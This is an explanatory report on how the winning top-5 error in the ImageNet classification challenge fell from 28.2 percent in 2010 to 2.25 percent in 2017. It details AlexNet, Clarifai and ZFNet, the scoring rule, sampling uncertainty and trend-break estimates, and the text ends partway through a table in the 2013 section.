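# The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge, 2012 to 2017

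## The contest, its scoring rule and the winning errors from 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a computer vision contest held every year from 2010 to 2017. Its best-known task was image classification, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories such as "red fox", "water bottle" and "restaurant". The program could make five guesses per photograph. In 2010, all five of the winner's guesses were wrong for 28.2 percent of the test images. By 2017, that figure was 2.25 percent. The error began to fall steeply in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won by a wide margin with a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that learns its own visual features from examples. A year later, most entrants were using one.

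*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives yearly counts that add up to 727 entries, but people mostly remember the winners. The list of winning errors is often cited to show how fast AI has progressed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, presents it as a fair proxy for a decade of work in the field, next to an error of about 5 percent for a trained human. Whether the errors fell steadily, and how quickly they passed the human level, depends a good deal on which entries one counts and when the contests took place.

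### The images, the labels and the networks

The contest used only part of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' paper and the main account of how the contest worked, reports that by August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For the contest, the organisers picked 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. They gathered photographs by querying Flickr and other search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the intended object. Each picture was given one label, even if it showed several things. A small share of the labels are wrong, which matters much more at an error of 2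 or 3 percent than at 16 percent.

From 2012 on, contestants had 1,281,167 labelled images to train on, between 732 and 1,300 per category. They also had a validation set of 50,000 images with public labels, for comparing versions of their programs. The test set had a further 100,000 images, 100 per category, without labels. Contestants submitted their guesses and the organisers scored them. The labels were hidden because a team that could score itself on the test set as often as it liked could keep whichever version happened to suit those images, and its score would then overstate how well the program worked. The organisers released the 2010 test labels afterwards but kept the later ones hidden. ImageNet, the project behind the collection, runs a scoring server for researchers and asks them to submit no more than twice a week.

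The test did not hold still at first. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, because they were adding a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object, and it is hard to draw a box around "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they swapped out another 90 to make room for more breeds of dog, of which the contest then had 120. Only 639 categories served in all of the first five contests. Since 679 had survived the first change, 50 of the 90 that went in 2012 must have come in just the year before. The test set also shrank, from 150,000 images in 2010 to 100,000 in 2011. After 2012 the organisers left the categories and the classification images alone until the contest ended. (ImageNet did update the test set in October 2019, too late to affect any contest result.)

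Russakovsky and colleagues treat the results before and after these changes as comparable, reasoning that the scale of the task stayed the same. That is probably good enough for a curve that falls by a factor of more than twelve, though one lab's results suggest that the 2012 test was slightly harder. Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) won in 2011 with an error of 25.8 percent. In 2012 it entered jointly with the French institute INRIA, using the same family of methods and a new training scheme that the team, in its note to ImageNet (2012), rated as about 2 percent better on the validation set. The joint entry's error was 27.1 percent. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single lab and the two systems were not identical. If the 2012 test was harder, the drop in the winning error from 25.8 to 16.4 percent that year slightly understates the gain.

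The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed features and a fairly simple classifier trained on the data. Every later winner was a convolutional network. Such a network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the grid. Each filter is a small block of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a new grid with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer processes the previous layer's output in the same way, until the last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category. The five categories with the highest scores are the network's guesses.

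Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The program takes a batch of labelled images, computes its scores, and measures how far they are from putting all the probability on the right labels. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that gap, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this process, going through the whole training set many times. The designers choose the architecture (how many layers, what size of filter, how the layers connect) and the details of training, and they use the validation set to make these choices. Winning entries were usually ensembles, meaning that the team trained several networks and averaged their predictions.

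### Top-5 error

The contest's measure is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the labelled category is not among the program's five guesses. In symbols:

$$\text{top-5 error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{j=1,\dots,5} d(c_{ij},C_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $C_i$ is the label of image $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the program's $j$-th guess for it. The function $d$ is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 otherwise, so the minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them is right.

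Three invented images illustrate the scoring. The first has the label "red fox", and the program guesses red fox, kit fox, grey fox, coyote and dhole. The five values of $d$ are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the minimum is 0 and the image counts as correct. The second shows a cluttered desk and has the label "water bottle". The guesses are laptop, mouse, desk, water bottle and coffee mug. The fourth guess matches, so the minimum is again 0. The third image has the label "hook", and the program guesses nail, screw, corkscrew, safety pin and chain. None of these match, so the image scores 1. The top-5 error is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 33.3 percent. The top-1 error counts only the first guess, so the second image is also wrong and the error is 66.7 percent.

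The organisers allowed five guesses because pictures like the desk show several objects but have only one label, and a program cannot tell which object the label refers to. The rule is more lenient than that reason requires, since a program also gets credit for ranking the right breed of dog fourth in a photograph of a single dog. Top-5 error can be much lower than top-1 error. Andrew Howard, a 2013 contestant, told the organisers that his system had a top-5 error of 14.2 percent and a top-1 error of 34.7 percent on the same validation images (ImageNet, *Results of ILSVRC2013*, 2013). In the first two contests, the organisers also computed the top-1 error and a third measure that penalised confusing two similar categories less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 error.

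From 2015, the challenge no longer had a separate classification task (ImageNet, 2015). Teams had to submit a box with each guess, though those interested only in classification could use the whole image as the box. The organisers still published the error for the labels alone, so the winner for each year from 2015 to 2017 is the entry with the lowest classification error in what was officially a localisation task. The team with the lowest classification error also came first in localisation in 2015 and 2016, but not in 2017.

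### The results and the dates

Russakovsky and colleagues tabulate the results up to 2014. The 2015 and 2016 results are on ImageNet's results pages for those years, and Park and colleagues give the 2017 results. A provided-data entry was trained only on the images that the organisers supplied, while an outside-data entry also used other images or annotations. A dash marks a year for which the table gives no outside-data figure.

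| Year | Winning team | System | Provided-data error (%) | Best outside-data error (%) | Submission deadline | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | Hand-designed features, linear classifier | 28.2 | – | 30 August | 3 September |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed features, linear classifier | 25.8 | – | 20 October | 26 October |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | AlexNet | 16.4 | 15.3 (same team) | 30 September | 13 October |
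| 2013 | Clarifai | Ensemble of convolutional networks | 11.7 | 11.2 (same team) | 15 November, updates to 22 November | Between 22 November and 7 December |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 11.4 (CASIAWS) | 15 August | 18 August |
| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research) | ResNet | 3.57 | – | 13 November | 10 December |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Ensemble of convolutional networks | 2.99 | 2.99 (same team) | 9 September | 26 September |
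| 2017 | WMW (Momenta and Oxford) | SENet | 2.25 | 2.71 (NUS-Qihoo) | 30 June | 17 July |

The contest was held once each calendar year, but at uneven intervals. Entries closed at the end of August in 2010 (ImageNet, 2010), in the second half of October in 2011 (ImageNet, 2011) and, after an extension, on the last day of September in 2012 (ImageNet, 2012). The seven gaps between deadlines from 2010 to 2017 were roughly 14, 11, 13.5, 9, 15, 10 and 10 months. The August 2014 deadline, which ImageNet (2014) described as firm, came nine months after the previous one, and the 2015 deadline came fifteen months later. A chart with evenly spaced years therefore overstates the time behind GoogLeNet's improvement in 2014 and understates the time behind ResNet's in 2015. Deadlines are better than results dates for measuring pace, because the programs were finished by then, while the results dates also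 depended on the organisers' workload. The 2016 results were published three days later than planned (ImageNet, 2016), and the 2017 results twelve days later, on 17 July instead of 5 July (ImageNet, 2017). In 2017 the organisers had extended the deadline for a separate video task to 7 July, which by itself made the original results date impossible.

The organisers must have published the 2013 results in the two weeks before 7 December, when they presented them at a workshop, according to the workshop page of ImageNet (2013). The news list of ImageNet (2013) dates the results to 14 November, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because that is the day before the submission deadline and more than a week before the last date for updates. The list is unreliable elsewhere too, since it dates the opening of the 2013 test server to February 2013, six months before the contest data existed.

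### Why published curves disagree

Sources give the winning error for 2012 as either 15.3 or 16.4 percent because the winning team, SuperVision, achieved both. Its entry that used only the supplied images had an error of 16.422 percent, and another that also used the autumn 2011 release of the full ImageNet collection had an error of 15.315 percent. In 2013, Clarifai also submitted entries with and without extra data. An average of several networks trained on the supplied data had an error of 11.743 percent, and adding one more network, trained on 5,000 categories, reduced it to 11.197 percent.

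The choice changes the shape of the curve. With the provided-data figures, the winning error fell 36 percent from the previous contest's in 2012 and 28 percent in 2013. It is easy to mix the two kinds of figure by using an error of 15.3 percent for 2012 and 11.7 percent for 2013. The relative drops then become 41 and 23 percent, which makes the arrival of convolutional networks look more like a one-off jump.

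This report uses the provided-data figures throughout because those entries were all trained on the same images from 2012 on, and there is a strong one for every year. Outside data became an official track only in 2014, and the strongest teams mostly stayed out of it. The best outside-data entry that year had an error of 11.4 percent, far behind GoogLeNet's 6.7. The benefit of extra images within a single team also shrank, from 1.1 points for SuperVision to half a point for Clarifai and, by 2017, 0.03 points for NUS-Qihoo, whose error went from 2.74 to 2.71 percent. From here on, "the winning series" means the provided-data errors of 28.2, 25.8, 16.4, 11.7, 6.7, 3.57, 2.99 and 2.25 percent.

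Other discrepancies arise because some errors are measured on the validation set and others on the test set. Research papers often report validation errors, because the validation labels are public. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper on the network that came second in 2014, does so for most of its experiments. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) builds its ImageNet curves from such published scores and says that test-set results do not differ significantly. The two errors are usually close. In 2015, a team from Qualcomm Research had 4.84 percent on the validation set and 4.87 percent on the test set. But another entrant that year, Faceall-BUPT, had 7.03 percent on the validation set and 7.50 percent on the test set, a gap that is too large to be chance and may come from tuning on the validation images.

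Rounding also matters when the errors are small. The organisers' chart in the slides by Park and colleagues has 0.036, 0.03 and 0.023 for the last three contests, with relative drops of 16.7 and 23.3 percent. The unrounded scores give drops of 16.1 and 24.8 percent. Some tables also skip contests. The one in *Introduction to Computer Vision* uses the provided-data figures but leaves out 2011, 2013 and 2016, so 16.4 directly follows 28.2 and a reader could mistake a two-year change for a one-year change.

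### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample of photographs, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. To estimate how much the scores would vary, Russakovsky and colleagues used the bootstrap, which resamples the existing data. They drew 100,000 images at random from the 100,000 test images, with replacement, so that some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They computed a program's error on that draw and repeated the process at least 20,000 times. They then discarded the lowest and highest 0.05 percent of the results to get a 99.9 percent interval. GoogLeNet's error was 6.66 percent, with an interval of 6.40 to 6.92 percent.

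The ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion gives the same answer:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0666\times 0.9334}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.00079$$

That is 0.079 percentage points. A 99.9 percent interval extends 3.29 standard errors to either side, or 0.26 points, which takes us from 6.40 to 6.92 again. The uncertainty shrinks as the error does. For AlexNet it was 0.38 points either way, and the formula gives 0.19 for the 2015 winner, 0.18 for 2016 and 0.15 for 2017. (This is only the luck of the draw in photographs. A wrong label stays wrong in every resample.)

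Sampling noise cannot account for any of the yearly improvements, since even the smallest, from 3.57 to 2.99 percent, is about three times the half-width of either interval. The winner's lead over the runner-up is sometimes less certain. It was significant at the 99.9 percent level from 2012 to 2014, but in 2015 MSRA got 3,567 of the 100,000 images wrong and a team called ReCeption got 3,581 wrong, a difference of 14. Because both systems classified the same images, the comparison depends only on those that exactly one of them got wrong. A lead of 14 would be significant at the usual 95 percent level only if there were no more than about 50 such images, and two separately built systems with over 3,500 mistakes each almost certainly disagreed on far more. The 2016 margin was 40 images. The choice of winner in 2015 makes little difference to the curve, since ReCeption's error also rounds to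 3.6 percent.

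## 2012: AlexNet cuts the winning error from 25.8 to 16.4 percent

### The winners of 2010 and 2011

In the first two winning systems, as was usual in computer vision at the time, people designed the features, which are lists of numbers describing small patches of a photograph. The program learned only how to predict a category from them. SIFT, a widely used feature, records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions within a patch. Local binary patterns (LBP) capture texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours.

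A photograph yields thousands of patches, so these systems had to combine them into one list of fixed length. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry used the same family of methods as the 2011 winner, and the team gave the sizes in a note to ImageNet. The program extracted SIFT and colour features all over the image at several scales. For each kind of feature, it had a statistical model of typical patches, made up of 1,024 clusters, and it listed how the photograph's patches differed from those clusters. Each of these lists, called a Fisher vector, held about 135,000 numbers. The program joined the two lists and passed them to 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category. Each classifier multiplied every number by a learned weight and added up the products, and the categories with the highest totals were the program's guesses.

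NEC-UIUC, a team from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers, won in 2010 with SIFT and LBP features and two ways of coding the patches. Its lead came from combining the two codings. In the 2010 results published by ImageNet, the team's entry with only one coding had an error of 34.6 percent, slightly worse than the 33.6 percent of the runner-up, XRCE. With both codings, the error was 28.2 percent. XRCE had used Fisher vectors, and in 2011 it won with a compressed version of them, cutting the winning error by 2.4 points to 25.8 percent.

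### How AlexNet works

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 challenge as team SuperVision, with a network later called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network in a 2012 conference paper, which a journal reprinted with a new prologue in 2017 (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017). The network learned its features rather than using ones designed by hand. The program shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central square, subtracts the average training image and passes a patch of 224 by 224 pixels to eight layers of learned weights. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

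| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,000 |
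| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, which gives 55 positions in each direction. A pooling step follows layers 1, 2 and 5 and keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. The windows are two positions apart, so they overlap, and the grid shrinks from 55 to 27, then 13, then 6 positions across. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every value in the layer before. Layer 6 receives 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values and has 4,096 units, so it holds over 60 percent of the network's roughly 60 million weights. The five convolutional layers hold less than 4 percent, because each filter reuses the same weights at every position. A function called softmax turns the last layer's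 scores into probabilities.

Each layer except the last passes its sums through a simple function before handing them on. Older networks mostly used an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, a small change to a weight makes almost no difference to the output, so training has little to go on. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit instead:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)$$

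A rectified linear unit replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output doesn't level off as the sum grows. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared it with tanh in a small four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. The network with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the one with tanh. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without these units.

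They trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, chips built for video games that can do many multiplications at once. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each processor held half of the filters. To limit data transfer between them, the filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 took input only from the previous layer's outputs on the same processor. Layer 1 produces 96 outputs, 48 on each processor, so the filters in layer 2 are 48 deep.

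A network this size can overfit, which means it memorises its training images and then does badly on new ones. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels of 1.2 million images carry about 12 million bits, compared with the network's 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two methods to reduce overfitting. The first was data augmentation, which means altering the training images without changing what they show. Each time the program used an image, it cut a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels from the 256 by 256 square and sometimes mirrored it. By the paper's count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048 (32 × 32 positions, times two), though the copies were very similar. The program also shifted the colours slightly at random to imitate changes in lighting.

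The second was dropout, which set the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half at every training step. A unit could not depend on particular other units, so it had to learn something useful in many combinations. For the test, the program used all the units and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images in batches of 128, or about 900,000 updates of the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues started with fairly large updates. When the validation error stopped improving, they manually cut the update size by a factor of ten, which they did three times.

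### What each part contributed

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the result is. The table below lists several ablations that Krizhevsky and colleagues report, with the percentage points by which each part reduced the error.

| Part | Top-1 error saved | Top-5 error saved |
|---|---|---|
| Two processors, compared with one and half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
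| Averaging the predictions for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling windows | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts in training | More than 1 | – |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 | – |

Response normalisation follows the first two layers. It divides each value by an amount that grows with the values from neighbouring filters at the same position, so a strong response from one filter dampens its neighbours. The figure for the second processor is probably too low, because the smaller network kept its full set of filters in layer 5 and so was more than half the size of the larger one.

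None of these parts explains the win. The four top-5 figures add up to 4.0 points, less than half of AlexNet's lead over the best older method. The parts that mattered most may be those without an error figure in the paper, since they made it possible to train a network of this size. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit first among their architectural choices. They also wrote that they would have had to use much smaller networks without random patches, and that the network overfitted substantially without dropout.

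*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), an earlier paper from the same group, reports top-1 errors on the 2010 contest images of 48.6 percent for a network without dropout and 42.4 percent for one with it. The best older method had an error of 45.7 percent, so only the network with dropout beat it. However, some of the 6.2-point improvement may have come from two large fully connected layers that the network without dropout lacked.

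### The margin over the older methods

The runner-up in 2012 was ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, with an error of 26.2 percent. It combined Fisher vectors from four kinds of hand-designed feature. Its error was 9.75 points higher than AlexNet's, and the 99.9 percent confidence intervals that Russakovsky and colleagues computed for the two entries are almost nine points apart. Oxford came third with 27.0 percent, and XRCE and INRIA's joint entry came fourth with 27.1 percent. Without AlexNet, the winning errors of the first three contests would have been 28.2, 25.8 and 26.2 percent.

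The best result from the older methods did not improve between 2011 and 2012, but the teams ranked below the leader did. ISI's error was 36.0 percent in 2011 and almost ten points lower a year later. The University of Amsterdam went from 31.0 to 29.6 percent after it adopted and extended the 2011 winner's method of coding patches. Teams were converging on Fisher vectors, and their errors were clustering at 26 to 27 percent.

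"Stalled" may be slightly too strong, because the 2012 test was perhaps harder. Amsterdam's results, like XRCE's, point that way. The Amsterdam team told ImageNet that its error on the validation set was about 8 percent lower than its 2011 system's. If this means 8 percent of the earlier error, the drop was about 2.5 points, but the team's test error fell by only 1.4 points. The older methods may therefore have improved by a point or more beyond what the contest results show, which is still small compared with AlexNet's lead.

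A comparison on the 2010 test images avoids the problem, since the organisers had released the labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues give these errors:

| System | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, winner in 2010 | 47.1 | 28.2 |
| Best published older method (Fisher vectors, 2011) | 45.7 | 25.7 |
| AlexNet, a single network | 37.5 | 17.0 |

On the 2010 test images, AlexNet made 40 percent fewer top-5 errors than that year's winner. Older methods had cut the error by 2.5 points by 2011, and "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, still cited that 2011 result as the best published when it came out at the end of 2012. The comparison favours AlexNet a little, because its designers could score themselves on these images as often as they liked and ran most of their experiments on them, while the 2010 contestants never saw the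 labels. But this can't have mattered much, because AlexNet did about as well in the 2012 challenge, when the labels were hidden.

Results on the 2010 images also show that dog breeds do not explain AlexNet's margin in 2012. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds for the 2012 contest, and a network that learns its own features might be unusually good at telling breeds apart. Great Dane was one of the categories with the largest gaps in ImageNet's analysis, with AlexNet's accuracy 39 points higher than ISI's. But a single AlexNet network beat the best older method by 8.7 points on the 2010 images, which predate the change, and by about 8.0 points in 2012. The single network's error in 2012 was 18.2 percent, and the winning entry reduced this to 16.4 percent by averaging five networks.

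AlexNet was also ahead on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its largest lead was 52 points, for "weasel", while ISI's largest leads were only 6 points, for "fountain", "jigsaw puzzle" and "chainlink fence". Both systems did badly on plain household objects such as ladles, of which AlexNet recognised 31 percent and ISI 11 percent. AlexNet's overall lead was larger outside the contest. On a 2009 version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a variant with one more convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9 percent, against 60.9 percent for the best published result.

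### Was it a break in the trend?

AI Impacts, a research project that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, estimated AlexNet's lead in years. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates how long the field would have taken to reach AlexNet's result if the winning error had kept falling at its pre-2012 rate. It puts AlexNet 3 years ahead of the trend on the raw error, 4 years on the logarithm of the error, and 6 years on 1 divided by the error.

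The three answers are easy to reproduce. If $g$ is the error on the chosen scale, then

$$\text{years ahead}=\frac{g_{2012}-g_{2011}}{g_{2011}-g_{2010}}-1$$

The fraction is the progress from 2011 to 2012 divided by the progress from 2010 to 2011. We subtract 1 because one year passed between the 2011 and 2012 contests. On the raw scale, the error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 2.9 years more than expected.

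| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change to 2011 | Change to 2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | −2.4 | −9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | −0.128 | −0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | +0.33 | +2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The choice of scale matters because steady progress means something different on each one. On the raw scale, the error falls by 2.4 points every year, so it would drop from 25.8 percent in 2011 to below zero by the 2022 contest. On the logarithmic scale, the error falls by the same share each year, here 8.5 percent, so the steps get smaller. On the reciprocal scale, the number of images per mistake rises by a third of an image each year, and the error falls more slowly still. All three lines predict nearly the same error for 2012,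 between 23.4 and 23.8 percent, but they take different lengths of time to reach 16.4 percent.

AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error more plausible scales than the raw error, because going from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than halving an error of 2 percent. That seems right, so 4 to 6 years is a better estimate of the jump than 3. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than 10 years, and AlexNet's was smaller than that on every scale.

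This conclusion is fragile, however, because the trend is based on two contests. Two points fit a straight line on any scale, so the data cannot show which scale is right, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The answer also depends heavily on the exact 2011 result. If XRCE's error had been one point higher, at 26.8 percent, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead on the raw scale and 11.8 on the reciprocal one, which is past the 10-year mark. Had it been one point lower, the figures would have been 1.5 and 3.2 years. A shift of that size is quite possible, because the organisers changed 321 categories between the two contests.

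The exact dates matter less. The calculation treats the contests as a year apart, but the first gap between deadlines was almost 14 months and the second about 11. Using the actual dates puts AlexNet 3.5, 4.9 and 6.7 years ahead. Using the errors on the 2010 images (28.2, 25.7 and 17.0 percent) with yearly spacing gives 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years.

The runner-up is better evidence of a break than any of these extrapolations, because it shows what strong teams could do with the older methods in the same year and on the same images. Including it also flattens the trend. A straight line through 28.2, 25.8 and 26.2 percent falls by only one point a year, and AlexNet is more than 9 years ahead of that line on the raw scale. There was a clear break in 2012, but it could be equivalent to almost anything from 2 to 12 years of progress.

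The jump also looks more sudden in the contest results than it was in the lab. In July 2012, the Toronto group's best top-1 error on the 2010 images was 42.4 percent, 3.3 points better than the best older method. The abstract on the conference's website (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives 39.7 percent and seems to describe an earlier version of the network, with 500,000 units instead of 650,000. The final paper gives 37.5 percent. The three figures may not all use the same averaging over patches, but they suggest that more than half of AlexNet's lead over the older methods came from several months of further work on a network that was already ahead.

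## 2013: Clarifai and ZFNet bring the error to 11.7 percent

In 2013 the winning error fell from 16.4 to 11.7 percent. The winner was Clarifai, a company that Matthew Zeiler had just started. Many timelines instead credit the result to ZFNet, a network by Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University (NYU). Zeiler and Fergus had a separate entry under the codename ZF, which came third with an error of 13.5 percent.

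### Two entries by the same researcher

Zeiler told Tyler Irving, in an interview for the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, that Clarifai began when he started building new models on his own in his apartment. In 2013 he submitted both these and the NYU models. According to the notes that the two teams sent to ImageNet, both entries averaged several large convolutional networks trained with dropout and random patches, and both teams had used a visualisation technique of Zeiler's to help choose the design. At the contest workshop, Zeiler gave a talk called "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks", almost the same title as his paper with Fergus. These similarities probably help explain why people mistook the network in the paper for the winner.

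The name ZFNet came later. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) write only "our model" in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Surveys disagree on what the name covers. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) uses it for the network that classifies images, while *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses it for the visualisation tool. ZFNet usually means the classification network, which has eight layers and is closely based on AlexNet.

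The 2012 and 2013 scores are directly comparable.

| System | Best single network (%) | Best average of several (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 18.2 (validation set) | 16.4 |
| Networks in the Zeiler and Fergus paper | 16.1 | 14.8 |
| ZF, contest entry | – | 13.5 |
| Clarifai, contest entry | 12.5 | 11.7 |

Even the ZF entry, which averaged five networks with four different designs, was better than anything in the paper, and the paper doesn't describe all of those networks. Clarifai's lead over the paper is much larger. The error of a single network fell by 5.7 points from AlexNet to Clarifai, and the best network in the paper accounts for only 2.1 of them. Size doesn't explain the rest, since Clarifai's note gives 65 million weights per network, while the layer sizes of the paper's best network imply about 108 million. Zeiler's note to ImageNet doesn't explain it either. The 2014 conference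 version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* lists Clarifai's 11.7 percent next to its own 14.8 and describes its model as "some way short of the winner". The paper is therefore the best available guide to how Zeiler worked, but it leaves most of Clarifai's improvement unexplained.

### How the visualisation works

A filter in the first layer applies directly to pixels, so anyone can display it as a small picture. This doesn't work for a filter in the fourth layer, because its weights apply to the outputs of the third. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which patterns in a photograph set off such a filter. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse:

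1. Pass a photograph through the network as usual. At each pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest value.
2. Choose one value in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling, if the layer has any, by putting each value back at its recorded position and filling the other positions with zeros.
4. Replace any negative values with zero, as the rectified linear units do on the way up.
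5. Undo the filtering. If a filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 has a value of 3, write 3, −6 and 3 into the three places that the filter had covered. Where several filters cover the same place, add up their contributions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

The resulting image is blank except for the pattern that produced the chosen value. It is only an approximation, because the values that pooling discarded can't be recovered.

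The procedure is close to computing a gradient, $\partial h/\partial X$, which measures how much the chosen value $h$ would change if each pixel or intermediate value $X$ changed slightly. The two differ mainly in step 4, where the gradient is blocked wherever the network's own sum was negative on the way up, while the deconvnet blocks whatever is negative on the way down. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule and found the pictures much less clear. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that visualisation by gradients is the more general method.

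For each filter they examined, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest responses across the validation images. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer filters responded to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine patches for another fifth-layer filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the visualisation showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

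Pictures like these are easy to over-interpret, so Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across some photographs and recorded how the network's response changed. When the square covered the pattern shown in the visualisation, the filter's value dropped sharply. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face changed the network's top prediction to "tennis ball". This is decent evidence that the pictures show what activates a filter, though each shows only one value, and a layer's values work in combination.

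### From AlexNet's faults to ZFNet

When Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet in this way, they found two problems. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, in which sampling a fine pattern too sparsely produces a false, coarser one, like the ripples in a photograph of a striped shirt. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, which was four pixels.

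Zeiler and Fergus shrank AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and cut the stride from 4 to 2, so the first layer produced a grid of 110 × 110 positions instead of 55 × 55. The second layer also used a stride of 2, which brought the later grids back to AlexNet's sizes. The shortage of mid-range frequencies in the first-layer filters was visible in ordinary pictures of the weights, but they needed their new visualization method to find the aliasing.

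Together, the smaller filters and the shorter stride cut the top-5 error of a single network on the validation set from 18.1 percent, for a rebuilt AlexNet, to 16.5 percent. The paper doesn't give separate gains for the two changes. Part of the 1.6-point gain may also come from restoring the connections that AlexNet had left out between its two halves, which Zeiler and Fergus could do because ZFNet ran on one graphics processor.

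They also varied the size of both networks, training each version from scratch:

| Network | Top-1 error on training images (%) | Top-5 error on validation images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, rebuilt | 35.1 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet without layer 7 | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| AlexNet without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 22.1 |
| AlexNet without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 50.1 |
| ZFNet | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| ZFNet with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
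| The same, with layers 6 and 7 twice as large | 10.0 | 16.9 |

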